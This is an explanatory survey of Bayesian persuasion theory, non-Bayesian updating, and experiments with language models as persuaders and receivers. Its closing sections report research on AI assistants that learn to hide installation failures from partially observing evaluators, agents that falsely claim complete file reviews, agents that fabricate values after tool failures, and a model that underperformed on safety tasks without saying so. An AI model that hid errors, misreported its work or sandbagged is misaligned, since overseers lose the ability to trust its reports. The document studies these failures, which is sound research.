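Wu and Ye tested whether competition makes senders more honest. A box contains three red balls and seven blue ones. The sender, who wants the receiver to guess that a drawn ball is red, can choose a perfect detector, a noisy one or none. The noisy detector signals red for every red ball and a fifth of the blue ones, so a red signal means a 68 percent chance that the ball is red. If the receiver follows the signal, the sender should win 44 percent of the time with the noisy detector, compared with 30 percent with the perfect one. When there was only one sender, senders strongly preferred the noisy detector, and most receivers followed it.

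Wu and Ye then added a second sender, who wants the receiver to guess blue. He sees the first sender's detector and its signal before choosing his own detector. His noisy detector signals blue for every blue ball and a fifth of the red ones. If the first sender's noisy detector signals red and the second sender's signals blue, the chance that the ball is red falls from 68 to 30 percent, and the receiver should guess blue. The first sender would then win only 24 percent of the time with his noisy detector, so he should use the perfect one.

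In the experiment, competition gave receivers more information and higher earnings, but still left them well short of full information. The first sender still chose the noisy detector most often. Most of the improvement came from what the second sender added, and only a small part came from greater honesty by the first. The threat was weaker than it should have been, because second senders didn't always choose the best reply and receivers didn't always follow it. In practice, the first sender earned about the same with the perfect detector as with the noisy one.

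Results from other kinds of communication are mixed. Wu and Ye cite an experiment by Sheth in which competing senders disclosed more verifiable information. They also cite one by Battaglini and coauthors in which several committees did not give a legislature significantly more information than a single committee did.

### How people depart from Bayes' rule

Economists often describe mistakes in updating with a formula due to David Grether. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use it, along with several alternatives, in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*. For two states, it can be written as

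posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^β × (prior odds)^α,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the message is in one state than in the other. Bayes' rule sets both α and β to 1. If α is below 1, the receiver neglects base rates. If β is below 1, she responds too little to the message, and if it is above 1, she responds too much.

In the medical test from the beginning, with prior odds of 1 to 99 and a likelihood ratio of 19, the correct posterior after a positive result is 16 percent. Someone with α = 1/2 and β = 1 would put it at 66 percent, and someone with α = 1 and β = 1/2 would put it at 4 percent.

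A single value of β may not describe how one person updates. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, find that people respond too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. They argue that this happens because people perceive the strength of evidence imprecisely. For example, someone who treats every test as moderately informative will update too much after a barely informative test and too little after a highly informative one. Older experiments mostly used strong evidence, which may be why they often found that people responded too little.

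In another model, conservative updating, the receiver moves only part of the way from her prior μ₀ to the correct posterior μ. Her belief becomes χμ₀ + (1 − χ)μ, where χ is between 0 and 1. In a "motivated" version, she chooses χ by weighing accuracy against the comfort of staying close to her prior.

### Persuading a receiver who makes systematic mistakes

De Clippel and Zhang (2022), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, show that the concave closure still works for a large class of such mistakes, including Grether's formula and conservative updating, in which the receiver's belief depends only on her prior and the correct posterior. Let D(μ) be the belief she ends up with when the correct posterior is μ. The sender redraws his payoff curve so that its height at μ reflects the action she takes at D(μ). The correct posteriors still have to average to the prior however she updates, so he can read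 his best payoff off the new curve's concave closure as before.

In the prosecutor example, 30 defendants are guilty and 70 are innocent. A conservative judge with χ = 1/2 moves only halfway from the 30 percent prior to the correct posterior, so she reaches the 50 percent needed to convict only if the correct posterior is at least 70 percent. This bias makes her harder to fool. The prosecutor can incriminate only about 13 innocent people along with the 30 guilty ones, and the judge reaches the right verdict about 87 times in 100.

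A judge who neglects base rates does much worse. If the investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and a fraction x of innocent ones, the likelihood ratio of an incriminating result is 1/x. With prior odds of 3/7, a judge who follows Grether's formula convicts if

(1/x)^β × (3/7)^α ≥ 1, or x ≤ (3/7)^(α/β).

If the judge is Bayesian, the prosecutor can incriminate the usual 3/7 of innocent defendants. With α = 1/2 and β = 1, the share rises to about 0.65, or 46 of the 70 innocent defendants.

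| Judge | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of these judges, with no investigation | 0 | 70 |
| Bayesian | 60 | 70 |
| Conservative, χ = 1/2 | 43 | 87 |
| Neglects base rates, α = 1/2 | 76 | 54 |

The judge who neglects base rates would have done better with no investigation, because she would have acquitted everyone and been right 70 times. With the investigation, she convicts 76 people, believing that half of them are guilty, but only 40 percent are. The argument that free information never hurts a lone decision maker holds only if she responds to it correctly. This judge doesn't know she is making a mistake, so she has no reason to refuse the prosecutor's evidence.

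The formula also shows that only the ratio α/β matters here. A judge who gives both the base rate and the evidence half the weight a Bayesian would still convicts exactly the same people. The prosecutor's investigation harms the judge whenever α is smaller than β, meaning she underweights the base rate more than the evidence.

Base-rate neglect doesn't always help the sender. Suppose 60 percent of a seller's products are good, and a customer buys only if she is at least 70 percent sure that a product is good. The seller can sell 86 percent of his products to a Bayesian. A customer with α = 1/2 gives too little weight to the fact that most products are good, so he can sell her only 81 percent. According to Cheng and colleagues, de Clippel and Zhang prove that, within a broad class of updating rules, no rule is better for the sender than another in every persuasion problem.

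Some shortcuts from the standard theory can also fail when the receiver's updating is biased. For example, a sender facing a Bayesian receiver can merge all the messages that lead to the same action. With three or more states, however, a biased receiver might convict after either of two reports but acquit if she knew only that one of them had occurred.

#### Giving the evidence in steps

A sender never gains by dividing information into stages if the receiver is Bayesian, but Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, find that he often does if she is conservative. When the first investigation clears a defendant, he is certainly innocent, but the conservative judge moves only halfway from 30 percent to zero, leaving her estimate of his guilt at 15 percent. The prosecutor can then order a second investigation that would incriminate every guilty person and one in 32 innocent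 people. An incriminating result raises her estimate from 15 percent to 50, and she convicts. This adds about two convictions per 100 defendants, all of them wrongful. A Bayesian judge would ignore the second investigation because the first had already proved innocence.

*Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) studies gradual disclosure for a wider range of updating rules. It points out that earlier work on non-Bayesian receivers let the sender run only one experiment. That assumption can understate the sender's influence, at least over conservative receivers.

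### Sender and receiver with different priors

With β = 1, the judge who neglects base rates behaves like a Bayesian who starts with a 40 percent probability of guilt. The prosecutor can therefore treat her mistake as a disagreement about the prior. Alonso and Câmara studied such disagreements in another 2016 paper, *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*. In their model, both parties use Bayes' rule and know each other's priors, and neither changes their mind just because the other disagrees. They agree on how likely each message is in each state, so the sender can calculate the receiver's posterior belief from his own.

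Disagreement gives the sender a new reason to provide information. With a common prior, he can't expect evidence to move the receiver's belief in any particular direction. If he is more optimistic than she is, he expects good evidence to raise her opinion. Suppose a firm wants to maximize a customer's estimate of the probability that its product works. The firm is 60 percent sure the product works, and she is 30 percent sure. A fully revealing trial raises the firm's expectation of her estimate from 0.3 to 0.6. If the firm were only 10 percent sure, it would provide no trial.

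With three or more states, even a pessimistic sender can usually benefit from revealing some information. Suppose a product's quality is 0, 1 or 2. The customer thinks each is equally likely, so her estimate is 1. The firm thinks the probabilities are 50, 10 and 40 percent, so its estimate is 0.9. If a trial revealed the exact quality, the firm would expect the customer's estimate to fall to 0.9 on average. If the trial revealed only whether the quality is 2, the firm would expect her estimate to be 2 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6, which averages 1.1. The firm prefers the second trial because it thinks quality 2 is more likely than the customer does, even though its overall estimate is lower.

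Only the firm expects these gains. If the customer's prior is the accurate one, no trial will raise her estimate on average. An overconfident firm may therefore commission a trial that helps its customers but disappoints the firm.

All of this assumes that both parties consider the same states possible. Galperti (2015) studies a persuader who knows of possibilities that the audience has ruled out. Evidence for one of them has zero probability under the audience's prior, so Bayes' rule gives no posterior. The theory therefore needs a further assumption about how people revise their worldview. The persuader must decide whether to surprise the audience or keep the possibility hidden.

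## Language models as senders and receivers

Researchers have begun to run persuasion games in which language models (programs trained to generate text) play the sender, the receiver or both. A model can play thousands of rounds cheaply, and its messages can be ordinary prose instead of fixed labels such as "red" or "blue". The experiments examine whether a model can change a receiver's mind, whether it chooses the messages the theory prescribes for a sender, and whether it revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule. A model can do well on one of these tasks and badly on the others.

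### Can a model change another model's mind?

Cheng and You took 475 contested claims from four collections of human debates, including the website debate.org and the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. One claim was that seatbelt laws are partly a way to raise money from fines. A sender model argued for each claim in either one message or three rounds. Cheng and You instructed the receiver, Meta's small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to behave as a Bayesian who knows that the sender is trying to influence it. The receiver rated its support for the claim from 1 (complete opposition) to 7 (complete support), and the persuasion gain was the rise in this rating.

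| Sender | Average gain, one message | Average gain, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |

Newer models have since replaced the top three. The ranking follows general ability fairly closely, but the size of the gains depends heavily on the receiver. With a single message, DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B by 0.23 points and Mistral-7B by 1.48. Even Llama-3.2-3B, a much weaker sender with 3 billion parameters, moved Mistral-7B by 1.21.

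Cheng and You then trained this 3-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on about 2,700 debates, using the persuasion gain as the reward. Its three-round gain against Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.21 to 0.38, close to the gains of the untrained 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models but far below that of DeepSeek-R1. The better of the two training methods also raised its gain against Mistral-7B, which was not used in training, from 1.34 to 1.67, so the model learned more than how to exploit one receiver. With one message, however, its gain against Llama-3.1-8B was still only 0.03.

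To check that the receiver behaved sensibly, Cheng and You had 45 people judge 149 transcripts. The readers thought the receiver had changed its view in a reasonable direction 77 percent of the time in the first round and 85 percent in the third. They rated the size of the changes at about 5 out of 7 for reasonableness. But the instructions allowed more support, less support or no change to count as reasonable, depending on the message. The check shows that the receiver's reactions look plausible to people, but not that they match a correct posterior or that the same arguments would persuade the readers.

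### Is this Bayesian persuasion?

The debate game is much closer to cheap talk than to Bayesian persuasion because it lacks the commitment that Bayesian persuasion assumes. The sender is instructed to argue for the claim and publishes no rule for what it would write if the claim were false, so the receiver has no likelihoods to put into Bayes' rule.

The sender can also invent evidence, which the standard model rules out. In one sample transcript, DeepSeek-R1 supports its case with precise figures on prison sentences and evictions. The game does not check whether such figures are true.

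The size of the gains is another reason for doubt. Suppose each claim deserves some level of support between 1 and 7, and the receiver reports the whole number nearest to the level it expects. If its prior is accurate, messages can't raise the level it expects on average. Rounding can lower the first rating and raise the second by at most half a point each, so the average gain can't exceed 1. DeepSeek-R1's gains of 1.27 and 1.48 are above that limit, so either the receivers started out too sceptical of these claims or they did not update as Bayesians. Having the sender argue against the same claims would help settle this, because a receiver that was merely too sceptical should not lower its ratings on average in response.

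Cheng and You see two signs that the senders follow the theory. Gains were generally larger when the receiver began with medium or high confidence in the claim, which only partly matches the theory's prediction that gains are largest at intermediate beliefs. Larger models' messages also became less alike over the rounds, which Cheng and You interpret as adaptive disclosure. The drop in similarity is weak evidence, since a sender can repeat the same information in new words. A stronger test would compare the messages with the best information structure in a game where that structure can be calculated.

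### Telling the receiver the sender's rule

Li and colleagues use three games with known solutions. In the first, a professor writes recommendation letters for students, a third of whom are strong. This is the school's grading problem with a slightly different prior, so the professor should recommend every strong student and half of the weak ones. The second is the prosecutor's problem, except that the prosecutor selects from existing evidence instead of designing an investigation. In the third, police decide how predictable to make their patrols.

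Language models play both roles. Each side's strategy is a prompt, meaning the written instructions given to its model. A prompt might ask the professor for a positive tone or for less detail. A search program repeatedly proposes new prompts for both sides and calculates how often each side should use each one. Li and colleagues imitate commitment by copying the important parts of the sender's prompt into the receiver's. They also penalize the sender when the receiver would do better by disobeying.

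In the simplest version, another model reduced each letter to "recommend" or "don't recommend". After ten rounds of search, the two sides' incentive to change strategy had fallen to about 0.1 on the payoff scale. As the theory predicts, the senders described strong students accurately and described some weak students as strong. Results were slightly worse when the receiver had to interpret full letters.

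This shows that a search designed around the theory can find messages close to the ones it recommends, but not that a model would choose them unprompted. The models tended not to hide information, so Li and colleagues added a step that pushes them to hide more. Removing the obedience penalty also changed the rate of lying considerably.

Removing the sender's rule from the receiver's prompt made little difference. In theory it should matter a great deal, because an employer should ignore the letters if the sender hasn't committed to a rule. Li and colleagues suggest this happened because repeated interaction gives the sender a reputation to protect. But the result would look the same if the receiver had never paid much attention to the rule.

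In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the sender states the rule in the message itself. For example, a car seller might write that if the car were bad, there would be an 80 percent chance he would lie about it. A buyer who starts at even odds and believes this should raise her probability that the car is good to 1/1.8, or 56 percent. However, the stated rule is itself cheap talk, because the seller writes it after seeing the car and nothing stops him from stating a lower chance of lying.

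The receiving models often accepted it anyway. When the scenario supplied the probabilities and payoffs, receivers accepted 98 percent of GPT-5's offers that included such a calculation and 63 percent of those that made an ordinary appeal. He and colleagues then used DeepSeek-V3.2 as both sender and receiver to test whether the receivers were following the reasoning.

| Calculation in the message | Accepted by receivers told about Bayesian persuasion | Accepted by other receivers |
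|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 55% |
| Irrelevant to the decision | 75% | 47% |
| Incorrect | 56% | 26% |

The receivers caught many of the errors, but irrelevant calculations worked almost as well as correct ones. People may respond similarly. Twenty-five AI researchers preferred the messages based on Bayesian persuasion 63 percent of the time, and comments from the group suggest that the calculations made the messages seem more authoritative, even to readers who had not fully checked them.

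A receiver might also learn an unpublished rule from experience. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (Probine, Karabag and Topcu, 2025) gives an upper bound on what the sender loses when the receiver has to learn this way. The bound is tighter when the sender uses fewer messages and when the receiver's best actions are easier to tell apart. The paper also finds that the sender should sometimes simplify his messages for this reason. A model that writes free prose has so many possible messages that its rule is hard to learn from experience.

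### Advisers with a bias of known size

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, treat advice from a language model as cheap talk, arguing that an AI adviser writes after seeing the facts and can't bind itself to a rule that others can verify. A deployed model might still count as committed for other reasons. Their benchmark is Crawford and Sobel's game, in which the sender sees a number between 0 and 1 and wants the receiver to choose that number plus a bias b.

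The planned test covered GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. Hasani Balyani and colleagues later added four reasoning models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3), which work through a problem before answering. These four are newer than the senders in the other experiments, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models. The eight models produced 39,569 messages.

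The benchmark measures how much a message reveals on a scale from 0 percent, when it is useless, to 100 percent, when it identifies the number to within a twentieth of the range. The averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required message format 16 percent of the time.

| Bias | Intervals in the most informative equilibrium | Information revealed in that equilibrium | Information the models revealed |
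|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 53% | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 33% | 91% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 22% | 85% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 18% | 82% |

As the theory predicts, the models revealed less when the bias was larger. But they revealed far more than in any equilibrium, because they typically reported the true number plus their bias. In the earlier example of a school that wants a course level 0.04 above each student's ability, a model acting as the school would report an ability of 0.51 as 0.55. A college that has learned the pattern can subtract 0.04 to recover the exact ability, but one that takes the report literally chooses the level the school wants.

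A strategic sender who expected this correction would exaggerate further, but the models did not. They behaved almost the same whether the prompt told them to maximize their payoff or stressed honesty.

Lack of ability does not fully explain this. When the prompt gave the number of intervals in the best equilibrium, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84 to 99 percent of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20 to 64 percent, and the four older models almost never did. However, the models may have been recalling a textbook formula. When the prompt gave a number of intervals that was too high for any equilibrium, Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected it in 9 to 35 percent of its messages, and the other models rarely if ever did.

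The models also had little reason to use intervals. The benchmark's receiver is a statistical program that learns from past messages what each report means. A sender who always adds the bias loses only b² against this receiver, or 0.0016 when b is 0.04, compared with 0.015 in the four-interval equilibrium. Giving the models the number of intervals raised their losses in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore caution that their results don't show what these models would do where vagueness is an advantage.

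They also report a mistake in their planned analysis. The program that interpreted the messages treated "Interval 7" as the number 7, so at the smallest bias it scored GPT-5.5's messages as revealing 17 percent when they revealed 54 percent. They found the error by checking the text of the messages. Other experiments that use one program to measure another's messages could go wrong in the same way.

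### Do models update as Bayes' rule says?

A model may be persuasive without being a good Bayesian. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether models' beliefs are consistent with one another and whether models can recover a posterior the experimenters already know. They found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when updating on evidence in a prompt. They also concluded that current models with suitable tools could already handle complex updates, so a receiver's accuracy may depend on whether it can run a calculation.

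*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports more favorable results. It repeats studies of human judgment with GPT-4o and Claude, and compares each model's posteriors with those implied by its own priors and likelihoods. Both models deviated measurably from Bayes' rule but came close overall. Some of these tests may have been easy, though. In one of the repeated studies, 99 percent of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios were infinite, in which case Bayes' rule requires certainty whatever the prior.

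Cheng and colleagues test whether the order of evidence changes a model's verdict, using criminal trials from London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A model playing the court receives the evidence in three parts, with the most incriminating evidence either first or last. A Bayesian who has heard everything should reach the same verdict either way. All six models tested, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, convicted more often when the incriminating evidence came first. Telling them to follow Bayes' rule did not remove the effect. Still, where the pieces of evidence were roughly independent, the larger models' beliefs were moderately correlated with the correct posteriors, and smaller models did worse.

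### Models as stand-ins for people

Experimenters often want a simulated receiver to make the mistakes that people make. Cheng and colleagues therefore put a bias equation, such as conservative updating or Grether's formula, into the prompt. When the incriminating evidence came first, GPT-5 convicted 87 percent of defendants after that part if told to be Bayesian, and 26 percent if told to move only part of the way from a reference belief to the correct posterior. Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell only from 47 to 41 percent. Even the much larger GPT-OSS-120B stayed above 90 percent under both instructions.

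Small models improved after reinforcement learning that rewarded them for stating beliefs close to the equation's answer. On biases stronger or weaker than those in training, Llama-3.1-8B's average error fell from 0.24 to 0.175 on the probability scale. These errors are measured against posteriors calculated from Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings of how strong each piece of evidence was, although human raters showed high agreement with those ratings.

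To compare the simulations with real courts, Cheng and colleagues estimated Grether's α and β from the verdicts in each of 446 court sessions. Simulations prompted with these estimates matched the historical verdicts better than simulations prompted with a description of the judge's character, by roughly 5 to 9 percent for the stronger models. The comparison somewhat favors the prompts with estimates, because the estimates already contain information about how each court decided.

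Researchers can also use simulated receivers to train senders. Small models trained against a mixture of biased and Bayesian receivers changed beliefs by 2.5 to 12 percent more than models trained only against Bayesian receivers. The advantage held against GPT-5-mini, a receiver not used in training. The senders seem to have learned to anticipate counterarguments and to use weak evidence more carefully.

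Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Information Design with Large Language Models*, use language models to predict how wording affects people. They assume that a slogan or description sets the receiver's prior, perhaps irrationally, and that she then applies Bayes' rule exactly to whatever the sender reveals. The language model estimates the prior that each wording produces, and a standard linear program then finds the best information structure for that prior.

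A small error in the estimate can sharply reduce the sender's payoff if he can't adjust the information structure. Suppose the prosecutor is committed to incriminating three in seven innocent defendants, and his opening statement leaves the judge 29 percent sure of guilt instead of 30. She then acquits everyone, and he gets no convictions instead of 60. If he can redesign the investigation for a judge who starts at 29 percent, he still gets about 59. Dütting and colleagues prove that, in general, a small change in the prior can make the sender's payoff jump when he can adjust only the wording, but the payoff changes smoothly when he chooses the wording and the information structure together. They also show that finding even an approximately optimal prior is NP-hard for a fixed information structure. The joint choice is easier to approximate.

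One test of the method used advertising for an invented outdoor clothing brand. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 read a real description of Patagonia's outerwear and estimated the probabilities a target customer would assign to a product being stylish, durable, both or neither. Fifty-five people compared the same possibilities in pairs, also from the customer's point of view. GPT-5.2's estimates were very close to the probabilities implied by the people's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 ranked the possibilities in the same order.

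The two models then rewrote the description repeatedly, with GPT-5.2 as the simulated customer. Claude Sonnet 4 made bolder changes and reached a higher score. However, the comparison with people used Patagonia's original text. The scores for the new versions came from GPT-5.2's estimates and the assumption that customers then follow Bayes' rule. An experiment with buyers is needed to test whether real customers would respond to the new wording in the same way.

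## An AI assistant that hides errors from its human evaluator

In most of the experiments above, a prompt told the model what to aim for. Training can also give an AI system a reason to mislead people, without anyone intending it. Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and training makes outputs like the preferred ones more likely. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF produces when the evaluators see only part of what the model did.

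In their main example, an assistant installs a graphics driver and may then install CUDA, a toolkit that lets programs run on graphics cards. The evaluator sees only a log. After installing the driver, the assistant can do one of three things:

- It can stop.
- It can try to install CUDA with normal logging, which records a success or a failure.
- It can try to install CUDA with error messages switched off. A success still appears in the log, but a failure leaves no trace.

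A log that mentions only the driver could therefore mean that the assistant stopped, or that it failed to install CUDA and hid the failure.

The driver is worth 1 point to the evaluator. Installing CUDA adds 10, a failed attempt subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts 1 more. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and an evaluator who sees a log that shows only the driver thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the assistant hid a failure. To her, the run is equally likely to be worth 1 or −5, so she values it at −2.

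| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any failure | 3 | 4.5 |

Normal logging is best for the human evaluator, but training favors hiding failures because that looks best to her. She values a visible failure at −4 and a hidden one at −2. Out of 100 attempts, she overrates each of the 50 hidden failures by 3 points, which raises her average rating by 1.5 points.

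A more suspicious evaluator would remove the incentive to hide errors. If she believes the probability that a driver-only log hides a failure is above 5/6, she values the log below −4, and training favors normal logging. When Lang and colleagues simulated the training, the assistant's behavior switched at exactly this threshold.

But suspicion can also do harm. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10 percent of the time, so the assistant should stop after installing the driver. Suppose also that the evaluator thinks 90 percent of driver-only logs hide a failure.

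| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA with normal logging | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any failure | −3.4 | −2.9 |

Training now favors an installation that will probably fail, because the visible failure proves that the assistant isn't hiding one.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

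Lang and colleagues name these two failures and define them exactly. A policy is a rule for what the assistant does in each situation. Let J be a policy's true average value and J_obs the average value the evaluator assigns to it. The overestimation error E⁺ is the average amount by which she overrates the policy's runs, counting zero for any run she doesn't overrate. The underestimation error E⁻ is defined the same way for underrating.

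Compared with another policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if its E⁺ and J_obs are both higher, and overjustification if its E⁻ and J are both lower. Neither definition refers to the assistant's intentions.

Their theorem assumes that what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened, with no randomness. Suppose the policy that looks best to her isn't truly best, and no truly best policy looks best. The trained policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best policy. The proof uses the fact that for any policy,

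J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻.

The trained policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so the left side is larger for the trained policy. Its E⁺ must therefore be higher or its E⁻ lower. If its E⁺ is higher, it is deceptive inflation, because the policy also looks better. If its E⁻ is lower, it is overjustification, because the policy is also worse.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result for language-model agents that people judge mainly by the final outcome. An inferior policy can look optimal only if it gains at least as much from the evaluator's errors as it loses in true value. In the first table, hiding failures loses 0.5 points of true value and gains 1.5 from the evaluator's errors.

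An evaluator who trusts too much can also lead an assistant to skip work. In Lang and colleagues' second example, the assistant can try to install NumPy, a software library, and half of attempts succeed. A success is worth 5 points, a failure −1 and no attempt 0. Normal logging records only failures, so an empty log can mean either a success or no attempt. The assistant can also produce a long log that proves a success, but the evaluator dislikes reading it and deducts 1 point. If she believes an empty log has a 90 percent chance of meaning success, she values it at 4.5 points, and training favors not attempting the installation. If she believes the chance is 10 percent, training favors the long log. In both cases, the best policy is to try the installation with normal logging.

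If the training process knew what the evaluator believed after each log, it could try to correct for her limited view. Lang and colleagues tested this correction in four versions of the two examples. Ordinary training had failed in all four. The correction led to the best policy in three, though they attribute one of those to luck. The correction can fail because a successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, so her comparisons show only the average value she puts on the two cases. A system could match all her choices and still assign a very high value to succeeding with the messages off.

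An evaluator's beliefs are also hard to write down outside such small examples. Li, Liu and colleagues instead train a second model to look for deception in the full record of an agent's actions. This reduced deception in tests on small models.

Showing evaluators everything would solve the problem of hidden errors, but they might still fail to predict the later consequences of what they see. *RLHS* (2025) addresses this related problem. For example, a shopper might rate an assistant's advice highly before the product arrives and turns out to be wrong for her.

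### What a Bayesian evaluator would conclude

In the terms of persuasion theory, the state is what happened during the installation, the message is the log, and the information structure is the assistant's way of recording failures. Unlike in the standard model, the assistant's choices affect the state as well as the message, and the evaluator doesn't see the information structure.

If the evaluator knew the assistant's policy and updated by Bayes' rule, she would not over-rate it on average. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs then equals J for every policy, even if her observations are partly random. This follows from Bayes plausibility, because the value she expects from a run is linear in her beliefs. An evaluator who knows that the assistant always tries CUDA and hides failures treats every driver-only log as a failure worth −5. She correctly values the policy at 3 and prefers normal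 logging, which she values at 3.5.

An evaluator can be right about assistants in general and still overrate one kind. Suppose 100 runs come from assistants that hide failures and 50 from assistants that stop after the driver. These runs produce 100 driver-only logs, of which 50 hide a failure, so her estimate that half of such logs do is correct. She overrates each hidden failure by 3 points and underrates each of the other 50 driver-only runs by 3, so her errors cancel. But training on her ratings favors the assistants that hide failures. Once every assistant hides failures, every driver-only log hides one, and her 50 percent estimate is no longer correct.

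*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows that an evaluator can keep her beliefs accurate when the assistant's policy changes between rounds, as long as she knows the starting policy, the rule by which it changes and how the environment works. Few evaluators know that much about a model in training.

The evaluator can be persuaded even if she knows the assistant's policy. Suppose most runs fail, and she approves a run if she thinks it at least 50 percent likely to have succeeded. An assistant that wants approvals can then do what the prosecutor does and produce clean logs for all its successes and an equal number of failures. If she instead scored each run by its probability of success, no pattern of logs could raise the average score. Selective reporting can therefore influence a Bayesian evaluator's decisions, but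 it can make her systematically overrate the assistant only if she is mistaken about its policy.

### How accurately agents report their own work

Recent tests show that AI agents often give people an incomplete picture of what they have done. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files, for example to check a billing service for security flaws. All the files fit within each model's input limit. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file, then compared the files read with the agent's final report.

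Agents left at least one file unread in 68 percent of 1,140 runs. In 80 percent of those incomplete runs, the agent wrote a misleading report, either falsely claiming a complete review or not disclosing the gap. Six of the models, with 100 runs each, misled readers in different ways.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Gap admitted | Gap not mentioned | Complete review falsely claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
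| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 10 | 5 | 42 |

Agents that made the false claims missed defects the researchers had planted in the files about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. A user who believed their reports would overrate their work, just as the evaluator overrates a failure that the assistant hides.

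Independent checks may reduce false reports of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that AI agents in customer-service tests reported 44 to 52 percent of their failures as successes in settings where only the agent could act, compared with 3 percent where a simulated user could independently verify the outcome. The settings also involved different tasks, so independent checking may not explain the whole difference.

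An evaluator is unlikely to catch hidden errors just by reading an agent's account more carefully. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told six older models to open files one at a time, and by default none of them did, although they often agreed to. Nine people who read only the models' text identified none of the 15 sessions in which a model had followed its instructions.

These tests measure what agents report but don't establish whether training on partial observations caused it. Lang and colleagues cite experiments by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues as more direct evidence. In those experiments, training led to deceptive behavior when evaluators had a partial view or limited time.

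Some false reports have a different cause. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) examines agents whose software tools fail to return a value. In 10 to 25 percent of cases, the agents made up a value or a reason for withholding one. They reported failures honestly when the tool clearly signaled them, and adding one sentence naming a failure state to the prompt cut dishonest answers about tenfold. Unlike Lang's assistant, which knows that the installation failed, many of these agents had to guess that something had gone wrong.

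An agent can also hide how well it could have done. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research tasks without disclosing it.

### Does a trained model commit to an information structure?

Kamenica and Gentzkow's sender is bound by a rule that the receiver can see. Researchers disagree about whether an AI system is bound in this way. One argument that it is rests on the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Once a developer stops changing them, the weights fix the probability of every response to every input, so the model can't switch to a different rule after an embarrassing result, as a school can when its grading policy isn't enforced. Boleslavsky and Shadmehr also list algorithms as a possible source of commitment.

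Hasani Balyani and colleagues take the opposite view, because an AI adviser writes after seeing its input and outsiders can't verify its policy. The timing alone doesn't rule out commitment, since a medical test also gives its result after contact with the patient, but its error rates are fixed in advance.

The lack of verification is a stronger objection. A user can't tell from a model's weights how often it would hide a failure. She could learn this from experience if the model stayed the same and she found out what had happened each time. But developers replace their models, and companies that build products on them change the instructions. If users don't notice these changes, the model resembles the school whose policy binds only some of the time.

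Fixed weights bind the finished model to a rule, but it may not be the rule a committed sender would choose. In the first installation example, a sender whose rule the evaluator could see would use normal logging, because the evaluator would value it at 3.5 and hidden failures at 3. Training instead led the model to hide failures, as a sender without commitment would, because the evaluator's beliefs stayed the same while the policy changed.

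*Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), suggests that AI systems may be able to commit more credibly than people. A system might share some of its code or its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. This would help only if the receiver had reason to believe that the shared material determines what the system does.

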